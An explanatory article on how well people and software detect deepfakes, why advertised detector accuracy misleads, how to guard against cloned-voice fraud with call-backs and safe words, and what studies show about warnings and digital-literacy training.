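People are poor at spotting deepfakes. FBK's researchers say that until a couple of years ago people could often sense a detail out of place or an imperfection in a voice, but that this has become harder. Even the older fakes were hard to spot. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), in which Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers, found an average accuracy of about 56 percent, where guessing would give 50.

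Software companies advertise much better results. Pangram, a firm that checks whether content is authentic, released a tool in 2026 that marks the suspicious moments of a video on a heat map and distinguishes partly synthetic clips from wholly synthetic ones. According to Dagospia, the company claims more than 98 percent accuracy without saying which videos it tested the tool on.

A detector's performance depends heavily on the choice of videos, because it does best on fakes made in the same way as those it learned from. Fakes in circulation come from newer generators, and people have compressed or cropped them, filmed them off other screens or put music over them. Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected such material for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), including 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio from social media and from users of a detection service. They scored freely available detectors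 by AUC, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks a fake as more suspicious than a genuine item. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the scores fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial tools did better, but the best one for video was right only about 78 percent of the time.

Binh Le and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025, when they tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. Companies have had time to retrain their tools since then, so we cannot infer from these tests how Pangram's would score today. But the tests do show that a detector's accuracy can be far lower than advertised when it is used on different material.

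Even a true 98 percent would be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake, with a detector that is right 98 percent of the time on both real and fake videos. It will flag

10 × 0.98 = 9.8 fake videos, and
990 × 0.02 = 19.8 genuine ones.

Only 9.8 of its 29.6 alarms, about a third, are correct. A detector that is right 78 percent of the time flags 7.8 fakes and 217.8 genuine videos, so fewer than 4 percent of its alarms are correct. A platform that automatically removed every flagged video would delete mostly genuine material. It would also give anyone embarrassed by a real video an official-looking reason to call it fake.

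The same detector is far more useful to an investigator who already has grounds for suspicion. If half the videos that reach her are fake, 98 percent of the alarms are correct. Camisani Calzolari made a related point about AI in medicine, which is a probabilistic tool, as a deepfake detector is. He told Maffioletti that errors from such a tool are "not only possible, but obvious", and that replacing a radiologist with AI, instead of having the two work side by side, means giving up some control.

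A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two programs trained on similar examples will often make the same ones. Phoning the person in the video is a much more independent check.

### Advice against cloned voices

Camisani Calzolari's clips with the Polizia di Stato offer general tips for what the force calls "conscious" browsing. Others give more specific advice on cloned voices.

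ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends in a factsheet on AI fraud that people contact relatives and friends on a number they already know. It also tells families to agree on a "safe word", a secret phrase to ask for when someone who sounds familiar calls with an urgent request for money. The FBI had already advised American families to agree on a secret word in December 2024.

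Calling back works because the potential victim chooses the number. The number displayed on an incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling. In the Crosetto fraud, the callers could make their calls appear to come from official government numbers, according to OODA Loop's *Deepfake scammers trick Italian VIP out of €1M, police miraculously recover funds*. Ringing the ministry's switchboard would have connected the victim to the real ministry, which is one reason the fraudsters insisted on secrecy.

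The fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, shows why the second contact has to be independent of the first. In February 2026 the fraudsters used a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and an AI-generated copy of a well-known business lawyer's voice. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that about €95 million went abroad and that €36 million was still missing in September. This appears to be the fraud that CaraComp put at $108 million, so that figure now looks more reliable than when its only source was a vendor's blog. The message and the voice would have seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same criminals. For sums this large, a bank needs a rule requiring a call back, because an employee who believes he is talking to an important lawyer may feel rude making one.

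A personal question foiled a caller in July 2024 who rang a Ferrari executive using a clone of the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the answer was recent and private. The name of a dog or a school is a much worse choice, because a fraudster who has collected somebody's voice from social media has probably found such details there too. A family password avoids this problem, but people have to remember it while frightened and replace it as soon as they have said it to a stranger.

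### Whether warnings and training work

In two online experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning participants about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated political videos. The warnings made participants more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real.

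The most important measure is discernment, the gap between how often people call fakes fake and how often they call genuine items fake. Suppose that viewers reject 50 percent of fakes and 20 percent of genuine videos before a warning, and 70 percent of fakes and 40 percent of genuine videos after it. They catch more fakes after the warning, but the gap is 30 points both times, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling fakes from genuine videos.

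A demonstration may do better than a bare warning if it includes a reveal. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment with a fake Barack Obama video, one version shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. About 28 percent of the people who saw this reveal were uncertain afterwards about what Obama had said, compared with about 35 percent of those who saw shortened clips without it. This supports television that explains its tricks, and it gives the makers of the defence ministry's Crosetto video good reason to make the reveal prominent.

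More recent studies have found that training can improve discernment itself. Dominique Geissler, Claire Robertson and Stefan Feuerriegel tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans in *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* (2025). The lessons included written tips, visual demonstrations, a game and an explanation of how AI makes the images. The best of them improved discernment by up to 13 percentage points without reducing people's trust in real images. That answers the worry raised by Ternovski and colleagues, at least for still pictures. It is also the best evidence for Camisani Calzolari's belief in explaining technology, since some of these lessons could be television segments.

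Training people to look for flaws will be useful for less time, because newer generators make fewer of them. In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2025, Katie Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of instruction on mistakes in AI-generated faces, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth. Ordinary participants without training identified 31 percent of the synthetic faces, and those with training identified 51 percent. That is a large gain from five minutes, but the trained participants still missed about half the fakes.

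A chapter in *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media* argues for building people's capacities instead of relying on detection alone. Its case studies, including a satirical meme and a fake television interview, examine how the type of programme or post changes what viewers expect to be true. The chapter offers a way to classify such material but includes no experiment to show that teaching this classification works.

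The evidence is better for teaching people to check the source. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) worked with 499 American secondary school pupils, some of whom had six lessons in "lateral reading", or leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about its publisher. Those pupils became better at judging online sources than classmates who had their usual lessons. The study did not test deepfakes, but the habit should remain useful as fakes improve because it does not depend on spotting a flaw in the picture. It is less useful on the telephone, where the caller wants an answer before anyone has time to check who he is.
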